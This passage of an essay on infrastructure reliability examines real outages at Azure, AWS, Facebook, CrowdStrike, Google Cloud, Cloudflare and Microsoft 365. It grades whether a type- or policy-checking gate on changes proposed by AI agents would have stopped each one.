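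One of their examples comes from Hadoop, a system for storing and processing large datasets. An operator changed a setting that controls authorization from "false" to "true". Both values are legal, and a security policy would encourage turning on authorization. But the new value made the program run code that contained an unknown bug. The error appeared only when someone later tried to refresh a queue of requests.

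In another example, someone raised a setting in HBase, a database built on Hadoop, from 0.1 to 2, although the value should lie between 0 and 1. A type check with that range would have rejected the change, but HBase had no such check, and performance suffered. The incident counts as "stopped by type" if someone had written down the range beforehand, and gets a weaker grade if not.

Typos and out-of-bound values still appear among the high-impact incidents in the Facebook study, so it supports validators less than this account suggests. A validator checks only the rules written for that setting, and Xu and Legunsen argue that writing a complete set for every parameter is too much work to be practical. A single setting can have several constraints. In their example, a setting gives the location of a security key file, which must exist, be in the right format, and be one the program has permission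 to read. The software checked none of this. Even a valid key may fail to open a connection, so they propose running the code that uses a value before deploying that value.

If a company already has good validators, a gate that repeats their rules would add little. Removing those validators when agents take over the work would still be a mistake. The 40 outages that Company B's validator prevented left no postmortems, so incident statistics show how much another check could add but give little indication of how many outages the existing checks prevent.

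### Code deployments

The estimate also leaves out binary pushes, the most common trigger at Google. Suppose an agent asks to deploy version 8.2 of a search program to all sites. The type check examines the request, not the program, so it can't distinguish a version that runs out of memory after six hours from one that works.

A policy check can do somewhat more, since it could require a record that the tests passed, a reviewer's approval, and a deployment that starts at one site. Google attributes 6.74% of outages to deployment planning and 20.23% to failures of the development process, and such rules might have prevented some of them. If the rules stopped one in ten of the outages triggered by binary pushes, which is purely an assumption, they would add 3.7 percentage points to the estimate. Most of that benefit would come from the tests and staged deployment, because the gate would only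 make sure that nobody skipped them.

Whether an outage is counted under code or configuration also depends partly on how a company releases software. Engineers at Facebook often deployed new code disabled, then turned it on for a growing percentage of users by changing a setting. If the code has a bug, the outage begins when somebody changes the setting, so a count by trigger would include it under configuration. The request to the gate contains only a feature name and a percentage, both probably valid.

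This practice may become more common. In Meta's *Configurations* (2026), an interview with two of its engineers, one says the company is considering putting all new code behind such settings, because reversing a setting is much faster than replacing a program. Configuration would then cause a larger share of outages, and a type check could probably reject a smaller share of harmful configuration changes.

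### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Newer statistics suggest that changes remain a leading cause of outages in networks and software. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports surveys of data-centre operators by the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability. Among 122 respondents who had experienced a major network outage in the past three years, 41% named configuration or change management failures as a common cause. This was the most frequent answer, although its share had fallen by nine percentage points in a year. That fall may be chance, because the sample is small and the margin of error on a single year's figure is also about nine points.

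Among the causes of IT system and software outages, software or firmware faults overtook configuration and change management, by 53% to 51%. The report interprets this as a shift of risk from operators' mistakes to defects in the software itself. But only 74 people answered the question, so the gap amounts to about one respondent. Respondents could choose up to three causes, so these percentages show how often operators mention a cause and can't replace Google's 31% in the estimate.

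The same surveys show that the first factor varies widely between operators. Power problems caused 45% of the most recent serious outages at data centres, whereas all hardware triggered only 2% of outages in Google's count. Google counted failures of services that run across many sites, where software can often move work away from a building that has lost power. A company that depends on one or two buildings will have more outages in which nobody proposed a change, so a gate would prevent a smaller share of its outages.

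One recent figure is more favourable to gates. APMdigest's *Data Center Outages Becoming Less Frequent*, which summarises the Uptime Institute's 2025 report, says that nearly 40% of organisations had suffered a major outage from human error within three years. In 85% of these incidents, staff had failed to follow a procedure or the procedure was flawed. Software that enforces procedures could prevent outages caused by staff not following them, but it would also enforce flawed procedures, and the 85% figure does not separate the two causes. Much of the work in a data centre is also physical, such as testing a generator, and would not pass through a gate for software changes.

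None of these surveys separates illegal values from legal ones, so they don't change the second half of the estimate. The engineers in the Meta interview give no shares either, but they describe what has changed since 2015. Earlier reviews found that safeguards the company had already built could have prevented many incidents, but some teams had not adopted them. In terms of the formula, too few changes were going through the gate. Most teams have now adopted the safeguards, and the engineers are mainly concerned about the number of changes, which AI tools have multiplied. If the number of changes triples and each is as risky as before, the number of incidents will triple too, even if a gate continues to reject the same share of harmful changes.

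## Outages in which a safety check existed and the change went through

The mistakes that Facebook's validators rejected left no postmortems, but large operators have described several changes that passed a check and then took down a service. Five of these outages come closest to a field test of a propose-verify-execute gate, because in each one the operator had already built a program to examine the kind of change that caused it. Some of the programs were more capable than type and policy checks.

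### Azure West US, 23 July 2026

This outage is the closest to the Site B example because the harmful step again withdrew routes. Two redundant paths connect a data centre in West US, a region of Microsoft's Azure cloud, to Microsoft's wide-area network, which carries traffic into and out of the region.

The proposal began as the repair of a single optical device, which sends data through fibre as light. Before such a repair, software lists the devices the work will affect so that other systems can isolate them. A defect in that software extended the list to every optical device on the way out of the data centre, according to the passages of Microsoft's final review in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026). A validation step meant to confirm that at least one of the two paths would stay available then ran on the longer list and approved the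 operation.

It did so because it tested each device separately. Imagine that path A runs through devices A1 and A2, path B runs through B1 and B2, and a path fails if either of its devices is out of use. With only A1 removed, path B still works, so A1 passes, and so does A2. B1 and B2 pass because path A works without them. All four results are correct, but removing the four devices together leaves no path. If D is the set of devices in the request, the first of these statements does not imply the second:

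1. For every device d in D, removing d alone leaves a working path.
2. Removing all of D leaves a working path.

The check would have worked if it had kept each device out of its model while testing the next. A1 and A2 would still have passed, but B1 would have failed because path A was already gone.

Microsoft said nobody had designed the system to process a whole data centre's devices in one request. If a check is reliable only for small requests, the gate should refuse larger ones. A limit of a few devices per request would be a much simpler safeguard, since it needs no knowledge of the network. A careful operator could have set such a limit in advance, so the generous grade is "stopped by policy". The strict grade is "needs system state", because there is no evidence that Microsoft used such a limit elsewhere, and the rule it did have, about keeping a path available, depends on the condition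 of the network.

Whether either safeguard would have worked depends on where the gate was placed. *Microsoft's Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026), citing Microsoft's preliminary review, reports that the path check ran before the extra devices were added to the list. The final review gives the opposite order. If the preliminary version had been right, even a perfect check would have approved the repair of one device, and software that ran later would have caused the harm. An agent's gate therefore has to examine the list of devices that the executing program will act on. Comparing that list with a digest of the approved request would also have exposed the change, if the request named its devices.

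The routes disappeared at 14:44 UTC. Traffic within the region continued, but almost none could enter or leave. According to the timeline in *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (Barua, 2026), engineers began to reverse the change at 17:45 and finished at 18:26, ending a network fault that had lasted three hours and 42 minutes. The last Azure services recovered at 19:41, so customers were affected for almost five hours.

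Engineers spent most of that time finding the cause. The physical links and the connections between routers looked healthy, and the symptoms resembled a routing problem between Azure and other companies' networks. Engineers stopped all physical work in the region but could not connect the outage to the repair, because the preparations for the repair had failed and the repair itself had not happened. Surfing Complexity guesses that the unfinished repair was missing from the log of events. If so, a gate's record of every command it sent to the devices might have shortened the outage, even though the gate's checks had failed to prevent it.

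Microsoft also had an automatic recovery and rollback system. It detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them, but it needed the same connection that the change had cut. A gate that requires less approval for changes that are easy to undo, as the UT Austin slides recommend, could let a change like this through. Restoring a withdrawn route is normally easy, so a reviewer would probably have marked this change as reversible.

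Barua's company, IncidentHub, monitors status pages and found 19 other services that reported trouble linked to the outage. Sixteen of them still had open incidents after Azure recovered. The true number affected is probably higher, because not every service names the supplier that failed.

### AWS, 19–20 October 2025

The result of a check can also become wrong before the change takes effect. DynamoDB is an Amazon database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into numeric addresses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains that DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which automation must update as machines fail and capacity grows.

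A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each endpoint (a name at which programs can reach the service) and the share of traffic each load balancer should get. A second program, the DNS Enactor, puts the plan into effect. Three Enactors run independently, in separate groups of data centres, so that DNS updates continue if one fails.

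An Enactor checks once, before it starts to apply a plan, that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the endpoints one by one. If another Enactor is updating the same endpoint, it waits and tries again. This is normally quick, but on the night of 19 October one Enactor had unusually long delays. The table shows what followed at the region's main endpoint, with invented plan numbers.

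| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | Plan in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirms that plan 110 is newer than plan 109 and starts work | Not yet active | 109 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying at other endpoints | Confirms that plan 150 is newer and applies it everywhere | 150 |
| 3 | Reaches the main endpoint and applies plan 110 | Begins to delete very old plans | 110 |
| 4 | Continues | Deletes plan 110 | None |

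Deleting the active plan removed every address for the main endpoint. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a later plan, so engineers had to repair them by hand.

The comparison in step 1 was correct. By step 3 its result was out of date, and nothing repeated it. Each update took place as a transaction, an all-or-nothing operation that kept two Enactors from mixing their plans at one endpoint. The remedy is to put the comparison inside that operation:

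apply plan p to endpoint e only if p is newer than the plan now in force at e

At step 3 this condition is false, because 110 is older than 150. The condition is the strong form of guard that He and Yu describe. A second guard could have refused to delete any plan still in use. With only that guard, the main endpoint would have kept an outdated plan for a while, which might have slowed some traffic, but the service would still have had addresses.

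A type check would have passed both plans. Even a rule that an endpoint must always have at least one address might have failed, depending on where the gate applied it. The last request was to delete an old plan, and such a request doesn't show that the plan is in use.

The strict grade is "needs system state", because comparing a plan with the one in force requires a fact about the running system, even though that fact is a single number. The generous grade is "stopped by policy", because an operator could have given each plan an expiry time and checked it at every endpoint using only the plan's timestamp and the clock. AWS does not give the length of the delay, but plans normally take effect quickly and this delay was exceptional, so an expiry time would probably have stopped the old plan.

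DynamoDB was hard to reach from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until 2:40 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon. The system that manages AWS's physical servers must renew a lease on each one every few minutes, and the renewals depended on DynamoDB. Once the database returned, the system tried to renew leases across the whole fleet, but there were so many that leases expired again before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, which restored the leases by 5:28 a.m.

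New servers then started without working network connections because of a backlog of network updates. Load balancer health checks failed for healthy machines, and automation took some of them out of service. A gate on DNS plans could have prevented these problems only by stopping the first failure. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* (2025) puts the potential losses from the AWS outage in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

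### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's outage began during routine maintenance on its backbone network, which connects its data centres around the world. A command meant to assess the network's available capacity "unintentionally took down all the connections in our backbone network", wrote Santosh Janardhan, the vice president of infrastructure, in a post quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands to prevent mistakes like this, but a bug kept it from stopping the command.

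*What Caused the Facebook Outage?* in Communications of the ACM notes that the command, the audit tool and the bug all remain uncertain, and a Facebook spokesman declined to add to the post. The strict grade is therefore "cannot tell". The generous grade is "stopped by policy", because Facebook says it built the tool to prevent such mistakes, which suggests that a suitable rule existed. That grade is a guess, since the tool might have needed the state of the network to apply the rule.

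A gate that classified commands by their stated purpose could have let this one skip the stricter checks. Many designs let an agent read data without approval, and "assess the available capacity" sounds like reading. Classifying commands by what they can change would be safer, though someone would have to know that a capacity test could disconnect the backbone.

The loss of the backbone set off a second failure. Facebook's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the routes that the rest of the internet used to reach them. The servers still worked, but they were inaccessible from outside. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for about seven hours. Employees lost their internal tools, and engineers had trouble getting into the buildings where they needed to make repairs. One estimate put Facebook's own losses at about $60 million.

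Two security specialists told Communications of the ACM that the bug was not the main problem. Fred Cohen, who runs a consultancy, argued that no single act should have such consequences, and that a dangerous operation needs more than one safeguard because all tools have bugs. Johnny Young, formerly of IBM, was alarmed that an audit tool could be a single point of failure. Both relied on Facebook's short public account, so they couldn't know what other safeguards existed. But their criticism would apply to any gate that is the only protection between an agent and an entire network.

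A bug in a safety check contributed to a smaller outage at Microsoft in February 2025. Engineers were removing temporary network components left over from an earlier upgrade, and a configuration file wrongly listed one DNS record as unused. Microsoft had a drift detection system to catch mismatches between the file and the live records, but a defect kept it from flagging this one. The removal went ahead, although a sign-in feature of Entra, Microsoft's identity service, still used the record. Even a more advanced check that examines the live system, as this one did, can fail because of an ordinary programming error.

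### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Azure Front Door receives internet traffic for Microsoft's customers at more than 200 sites and passes it to their applications. Customers constantly change their settings and expect each change to take effect worldwide within minutes. A control plane translates the settings into internal metadata, which servers at every site load.

The protection between the two was staged execution, a stronger safeguard than the basic gate has. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes ConfigShield, a system that sends each change first to a few "canary" sites and then to larger groups. The change continues only if errors and delays stay within strict limits at each stage, and the system rechecks the earlier stages. After a complete rollout, it saves the configuration as "last known good", the version to restore if something later goes wrong.

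On 29 October, a sequence of customer changes passed through two versions of the control plane and produced metadata that the servers could not handle safely. The changes were valid, according to a customer's summary of Microsoft's findings (Cambrionix, *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption*, 2025). Servers loaded the new configuration, served traffic with it and reported success. Later, a background task deleted the old configuration data, and a bug in how it counted the data still in use crashed the process that controls each server.

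Every health check had passed before the crash. Staged execution can contain a fault only if the fault appears while a stage is being observed. Suppose a rollout has five two-minute stages and servers crash 15 minutes after loading the configuration. The configuration reaches the last site after eight minutes, and the rollout finishes at ten, five minutes before the first canary server fails. In this outage, the faulty configuration had also become the new "last known good" version, which made the usual rollback unsafe.

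The outage lasted more than eight hours. When the controlling process crashed, it took down the whole server, and restarting it required reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours. CRN reports that Alaska Airlines and the retailer Kroger had problems and that the Scottish Parliament suspended voting.

Microsoft's preliminary review attributed the failure to a defect that let the change bypass the safety validations. Tiwari and colleagues later reported that the change went through the protection system, ConfigShield, and passed. A bypass did occur 20 days earlier, on 9 October. ConfigShield had blocked some incompatible metadata, and engineers were removing it by hand. Their operation did not go through ConfigShield, so the metadata spread beyond the canary sites and crashed servers, mainly in Europe and Africa.

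The two October outages correspond to different factors in the formula for the share of outages prevented. On 9 October the check worked, but a harmful change bypassed it, violating the assumption in He and Yu's proofs that every path to the target runs through the gateway. Microsoft then tightened its procedures to prevent further bypasses, but this did not prevent the outage on 29 October, when the change took the proper route.

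A basic gate would have allowed the customers' changes on 29 October because they were valid. It might have rejected the metadata if somebody had written down exactly which combinations the servers could accept, but nobody knew about the bug in the background task. Loading the configuration on an isolated server and waiting for the clean-up to finish would probably have revealed the crash, so the grade is "needs system state" on both readings. If the bug appeared only under real traffic, the grade should be "shows only in operation".

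### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

The CrowdStrike outage comes closest to a failure of a type check. CrowdStrike's Falcon security software runs deep inside Windows, where a crash stops the entire computer. To respond quickly to new attacks, the company sends customers small files that describe suspicious behaviour. These files are data, so the company can send them without releasing a new version of the program.

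Each file fills in a template with a fixed set of fields, and each field holds a pattern that Falcon compares with a value from the computer. According to CrowdStrike's August 2024 root cause analysis, a template introduced that February defined 21 fields, but the Falcon code that supplied the values provided only 20. The mismatch caused no failures for several months because every file used a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never needed to look up the missing value.

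On 19 July the company released two new files, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21. A program called the Content Validator had checked both before release. It was written for a template with 21 inputs, so it accepted the pattern in the last field. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20, accessed memory outside the list, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many affected machines crashed each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them individually. Microsoft estimated that the outage affected 8.5 million Windows devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

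Whether a correctly built gate would have stopped the file depends on what "correctly built" includes. The validator compared the file with the template's definition, and the file matched. In Bilal and colleagues' terms, the file was acceptable in the declared model, but the model was wrong about Falcon. Only a check against the real number of inputs would have rejected a pattern in field 21. That number was in CrowdStrike's own code, so somebody could have compared it with the definition beforehand, and the generous grade is "stopped by type". The strict grade is "needs system state", because CrowdStrike did not know of the mismatch. Running the new file on a single Windows computer would have been enough to show the crash.

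### How the checks failed

The five failures differ in ways that matter for anyone building a gate for agents.

| Outage | Why the change passed | Strict grade | Generous grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure West US | Scope: the check tested devices separately | Needs system state | Stopped by policy |
| AWS | Time: the check ran once, before a long delay | Needs system state | Stopped by policy |
| Facebook | A bug in the checker, with no published details | Cannot tell | Stopped by policy |
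| Azure Front Door | Time: observation ended before the crash | Needs system state | Needs system state |
| CrowdStrike | Wrong expectation: 21 inputs instead of 20 | Needs system state | Stopped by type |

A gate limited to type and policy checks would have stopped none of the five outages on the strict reading and four on the generous one. The range is wide partly because the sample includes only outages in which a check had failed, so neither figure is an estimate for outages in general. It is also wide because the generous grades for Azure West US and AWS are based on a gate with rules that the operators did not have, namely a limit on the number of devices and an expiry time for plans.

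The result is different if we assume that the operator's own check had worked properly. It would have stopped the changes at Azure West US and AWS, almost certainly the file at CrowdStrike, and presumably the command at Facebook. For Azure Front Door, the health checks would have needed to continue until the clean-up was over. In all five cases the operator had foreseen roughly the right danger. Microsoft knew that a repair must not remove both paths, and AWS knew that an old plan must not replace a new one. Checks that failed to establish what they were meant to were a bigger problem here than properties nobody had written down.

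These outages cast doubt on the assumption that a gate works as specified. The faults in the checks at Azure West US, AWS and CrowdStrike stayed hidden because ordinary changes never exposed them. Azure's path check was adequate for small repairs, AWS's version check for updates applied without delay, and CrowdStrike's validator for files with a wildcard at the end. CrowdStrike had cited earlier successful releases among its reasons for trusting the new files. But a thousand correct decisions about small repairs are little evidence that a check will correctly handle a request that covers a whole data centre. If agents propose stranger combinations of changes than engineers do, they may expose such faults sooner.

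The gate could refuse any change outside the range it has been tested on. This would have helped at Azure West US, though it would also have rejected some safe changes. It would have been harder to do at CrowdStrike, where recognizing a pattern in field 21 as unusual required knowing that no earlier file had used one.

Another is to add a second check, as Cohen recommended after the Facebook outage. The benefit depends on how closely the two checks are related:

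chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses when the first has

If two checks each miss 5% of harmful changes and their failures are unrelated, only 0.25% of harmful changes will get past both. But if both checks rely on the same bad device list, the second could miss nearly every harmful change that the first missed, and the pair would be hardly better than one check. A second copy of CrowdStrike's validator would have contained the same wrong assumption about field 21, whereas a test on a real computer would not have relied on that assumption.

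First reports can also put a failure in the wrong category. Microsoft changed its account of the order of events at Azure West US and of how the change got through at Azure Front Door. CrowdStrike attributed its failure to a bug in the Content Validator in its preliminary review, then traced it to the number of inputs the validator expected in its full analysis. Someone who relied on the first report about Azure Front Door would have counted the October 29 outage as a bypass, and might have tried to prevent the next outage by blocking a bypass that hadn't happened.

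## Outages that began with a valid change or with no proposed change

A gate can also work as designed and have nothing to reject. At Facebook, 22% of configuration incidents began with a valid change that exposed a bug. Five large outages in 2025 and 2026 show how a latent defect can cause a failure after an acceptable change or with no change at all. For each, we can write down the request a gate would have received and trace what happened once the change was allowed.

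### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

A service called Service Control checks that each request to Google Cloud comes from a caller who has permission and is within their usage quota. Every region runs its own copy, which reads its rules from a database in that region. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's full incident report, which describes two changes made two weeks apart.

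On 29 May Google released a version of Service Control with additional quota checks. The region-by-region release caused no trouble, because the new code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. If the code read a blank field, it would try to use a value that did not exist, and the whole program would crash. Google had also released the code without a feature flag, a switch that turns on a feature gradually, starting with the company's own projects.

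At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update added a quota policy that contained blank fields. The database copied the policy to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed worldwide when it read the blank fields, then restarted and crashed again.

A gate would have received one request on each date. The first was to deploy a new version in stages, as most policies require. The second was to add a quota policy, and whether a type check would have rejected it depends on the policy's blank fields.

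Google's reports suggest that a gate would have prevented the outage. In a short report the next day, Google (2025) called the update "invalid", and the full report describes the blank fields as "unintended". If these fields were required, even a very simple gate would have been enough.

But a field can be optional even if somebody meant to fill it in. Suppose a quota policy has fields for a daily limit and a per-minute limit, and many customers have no per-minute limit. The type check must then accept a blank in the per-minute field, and it can't distinguish a deliberate blank from a mistaken one. Google's database accepted the actual policy, which suggests that no rule at that level required a value.

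The same oversight could also have weakened both protections. An engineer who thought of blank fields could have made the code handle them or made the fields required. Nobody made the code handle them, so it is doubtful that anybody writing rules for a gate would have required the fields.

The source of the blanks is also unclear. ThousandEyes, a company that analyses internet outages, describes the fields as either empty or not properly initialized. If the program that wrote the policy to the database left them blank, the original request might have been complete, such as "raise this customer's limit from 100 to 200". In that case, to catch the blanks, the gate would have needed to examine the finished policy rather than the request.

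The generous grade is "stopped by type", because the code that read the fields already depended on their having values, and someone could have written that requirement as a rule. The strict reading requires evidence that Google knew to write such a rule, and neither report contains any. The strict grade is therefore "needs system state", because a test copy of Service Control would have crashed as soon as it read the new policy.

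A limit on blast radius might not have helped. The update went into regional tables, so it could have satisfied a rule that restricted each request to one region. The system then copied the update worldwide, as it was designed to do.

Engineers found the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes they had turned the new code off everywhere, using a "red button" they had built into it. In one large region, us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database, and full recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google's public status page was also down, which delayed the first notice by about an hour. Similarly, an agent's gate could not have approved the repair if it relied on Google Cloud to confirm who was asking.

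### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network receives visitors' requests on behalf of websites, filters out attacks and passes on the rest. The software that does this on each server is called a proxy. One part of it, Bot Management, uses a machine learning model to estimate how likely each request is to come from a program instead of a person. The model needs a list of features, which are the traits of a request it uses to make the estimate. Cloudflare generates this list as a file every five minutes and sends it to its entire network.

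Cloudflare (2025) published a postmortem on the day of the outage, which gives the following sequence:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database cluster. Users could already reach certain underlying tables indirectly, and the change let them see descriptions of those tables as well.
2. The program that generates the feature file asked for the columns of a table by name, without specifying a database. It had always received one set of columns, but now it also received columns from the underlying tables.
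3. The program wrote the duplicates into the file, which grew from about 60 features to more than 200.
4. The proxy reserved memory for at most 200 features. When it loaded the file, it detected that the limit had been exceeded, but no code handled the resulting error, and the proxy crashed.

Cloudflare reports that the number of rows more than doubled, but if the list started at 60 rows, it must have more than tripled to exceed 200. The postmortem does not explain the difference.

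A gate on people's changes would have received only the request in step 1, and its fields were valid. The change did not let anyone read data that had been closed to them, so it would have passed a security rule that checks for this. It was meant to improve security and reliability by applying limits to each user separately. The request did not mention Bot Management, so a human reviewer would probably have approved it too.

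A program generated the feature file every five minutes, without anyone proposing it. A simple check that refused any file with more than 200 features would have rejected it. The proxy applied this limit only when it loaded the file. If Cloudflare had tested the file before sending it out, the servers would have kept the previous version and detected new bots a little less well.

The two readings therefore differ over where the gate is. In the strict reading, it examines only the permission change, and the grade is "needs system state" because running the file generator against an updated test database would have revealed the duplicates. The generous reading treats each new file as a proposal, like the DNS plans at AWS, and gives "stopped by type".

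Cloudflare was rolling out the permission change gradually, but that didn't contain the damage, because every file went to the whole network. The gradual rollout also made the cause harder to find. A file was bad only if the query ran on an updated part of the cluster, so the network failed, recovered and failed again as good and bad files alternated. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which other companies host, coincidentally went down too. They stopped the bad files at 14:24 and restored most traffic by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

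### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare was protecting its customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each request in memory while scanning it, and engineers began gradually raising the maximum it holds from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the new size. They did not need the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they turned it off.

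Cloudflare (2025) explains that this second change went through a different system, which sends new settings to every server within seconds. The testing tool was a group of trial firewall rules, and a separate rule ran them through an action called "execute". Engineers disabled the separate rule with a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly turning off misbehaving rules. They had used the killswitch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but had never applied it to an "execute" rule.

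The older version of the proxy skipped the rule, as it should have. A later line of code then tried to read the results that an "execute" rule normally produces, which didn't exist, and failed. This bug had been in the code for many years. For about 25 minutes, Cloudflare returned errors for sites that used both the older proxy and Cloudflare's ready-made firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28% of its web traffic.

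If an agent had proposed the change, the gate would have received a request to disable one internal testing rule on all servers. The rule existed, the engineers had the authority to disable it, and the procedure allowed them to use the killswitch. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) notes that a system designed to improve reliability caused the failure. Gates may be especially likely to allow changes like this one, because turning something off or restoring an old version sounds safe. This change was also easy to reverse, unlike the one at Azure West US. Once engineers began to undo it, the old setting reached every server in about a minute. A policy that required little approval for reversible actions would have allowed the outage even if it had correctly classified the change as reversible.

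A gate might have flagged the request as unusual. The risk score of Bilal and colleagues includes a term for novelty, and no killswitch had ever been applied to an "execute" rule. But the gate could have detected this only if it had recorded the type of action in each earlier request. If it had recorded only the procedure and the person, this request would have looked routine.

The case for a rule about scope is stronger. Cloudflare had put its global configuration system under review after the November outage, and turning off a testing tool was not urgent. A careful operator could have reserved the global system for emergencies, so the generous grade is "stopped by policy". The rule would have to allow global changes in emergencies, because a killswitch is much less useful if it takes an hour to reach every server.

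The procedure in force allowed the change, so the strict grade is "needs system state". This grade was harder to decide than the others, because Cloudflare already used gradual rollouts elsewhere and had planned to extend them. But its plan was to make the global system safer, and there is no evidence that it had considered restricting that system's use in the meantime. A test on one server running the older proxy with the right firewall rules would have revealed the error.

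Cloudflare says a programming language with a strong type system would have prevented this bug. Such a type system checks the proxy's code, which is different from type-checking a request. It also doesn't prevent every crash. The newer proxy, written in Rust, which has a strong type system, avoided the December failure but crashed in November because its code did not handle an error. Cloudflare has since completed work that it says would have prevented both outages.

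### Microsoft 365, 12 November 2026

The Microsoft 365 outage does not appear to have involved a request that a gate could have refused. Users connect to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, through a set of gateway servers. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a latent Windows defect that made these servers stop responding under heavy load. The defect affected only the configuration they used.

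Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report, traces the defect to a July update that fixed an earlier problem. Microsoft deployed the update in stages over several weeks, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without causing harm. Load tests missed the defect because they used only older and weaker machines, which were less susceptible.

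The fault involved lock contention. Tasks on a server use a lock to take turns with a shared resource. Each usually waits only briefly, but when too many tasks need the lock at once, the queue grows faster than the server can clear it.

Three conditions brought the servers to that point. Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was out of service. About 15 hours before the main outage, a problem in Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, had caused Teams traffic to move automatically to the gateways that Exchange Online used. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak. Microsoft considers all three normal, even in combination, and says they would have caused no disruption without the defect.

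The effect of the missing servers is easy to estimate if the total traffic stays constant and the remaining servers share it evenly:

load per server = normal load ÷ share of servers still working

With 14% of capacity missing, each remaining server carries 1 ÷ 0.86 = 1.16 times its normal load, before adding the traffic from Teams. Traffic management moved users from unresponsive servers to healthy ones, which made the healthy servers more likely to fail. More than 80% of the servers were unresponsive in under two hours. With 80% missing, the same formula gives five times the normal load. Almost any gate would allow a request to restart the servers, but restarted servers failed again as soon as they received traffic.

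A gate could have examined events at several points, but each would have looked acceptable:

| Event | What a gate would have received | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Update in July | A staged deployment that fixed a known problem | Allow |
| Loss of 14% of capacity | Planned maintenance within normal limits | Allow |
| Move of Teams traffic | Nothing, or an automatic request to keep Teams running | Allow, if asked |
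| Peak traffic | Nothing | None |

For the outage in the second row, the preliminary report blamed the missing capacity on an "unrelated issue" from the previous day, whereas the final report attributes it to planned maintenance. If the final report is right, somebody could have submitted the maintenance for approval. But if the capacity was already missing the day before, as the preliminary report said, a traffic check at that time would have found that the remaining capacity was enough, because the Teams problem had not yet started.

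The daily peak was the last condition to arrive, and nobody proposed it, so the grade is "outside the gate" on both readings. Refusing to move the Teams traffic might have protected Exchange Online, but it would have prolonged the problem in Teams. Nobody knew about the defect that made the move dangerous.

The first public explanation made the trigger harder to identify. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reports that Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, named "three main factors" and counted the defect as one of them. The final report instead separates the defect from the three conditions that activated it. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, noted that only Microsoft's customers seemed to have access to the full preliminary report, which meant many outsiders had to rely on the shorter version.

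According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), users were affected from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day.

### Azure gateways, 30 September 2026

The Azure outage began when a temporary restriction on software updates expired, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). The restriction had paused regular operating system updates for a group of networking gateways, which connect customers' cloud networks to other networks. Many updates then resumed within a short period. Each gateway restarted and requested its configuration from a shared regional control plane.

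An earlier change had also increased the time that the control plane needed for each configuration operation. The two problems multiplied each other's effect:

share of capacity in use = requests per second × seconds per request ÷ number of workers

In an invented example, a control plane has 50 workers, each handling one request at a time. Normally 100 requests arrive per second and each takes 0.2 seconds, which uses 40% of capacity. Doubling either the number of requests or the time per request raises the load to 80%, which the control plane can handle. Doubling both raises it to 160%, and the control plane falls further behind every second.

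A faulty health check worsened the outage for customers with ExpressRoute, a private connection between their own sites and Azure. Each gateway has redundant instances, so one can carry traffic while another restarts. But the system marked restarted instances as healthy before they had recovered their routes, and the update moved on to the next instance. Some gateways then had no instance that had the routes needed to direct traffic. After about 30 minutes without a response from the control plane, the affected gateways loaded a locally stored configuration, which restored their connections.

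The outage affected at least 33 regions and lasted from 20:30 UTC until 02:15 the next morning. Engineers paused the updates after 75 minutes, but the control plane did not fully recover until they had rolled back the change that slowed it.

A gate on people's requests would have had nothing to check when the restriction expired. It might have examined three earlier requests: the change that slowed the control plane, the gateway updates themselves, and the temporary pause. The pause would have seemed the safest of the three. Giving it an end date is also sensible, because a forgotten pause would leave gateways without security updates. On the strict reading, this outage is graded "outside the gate" because an expiry date triggered it.

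The generous reading assumes that each delayed update had to pass through the gate again, as it would in the UT Austin design, where approvals expire after 15 minutes. A limit on how many gateways could start an update per hour would then have spread out the updates. To enforce it, the gate would have needed only the clock and its own count. Microsoft already designed ordinary updates to proceed gradually, so a careful operator could have set such a limit, and the generous grade is "stopped by policy". The limit would not have helped if the gate had approved the updates before the pause and treated those approvals as still valid.

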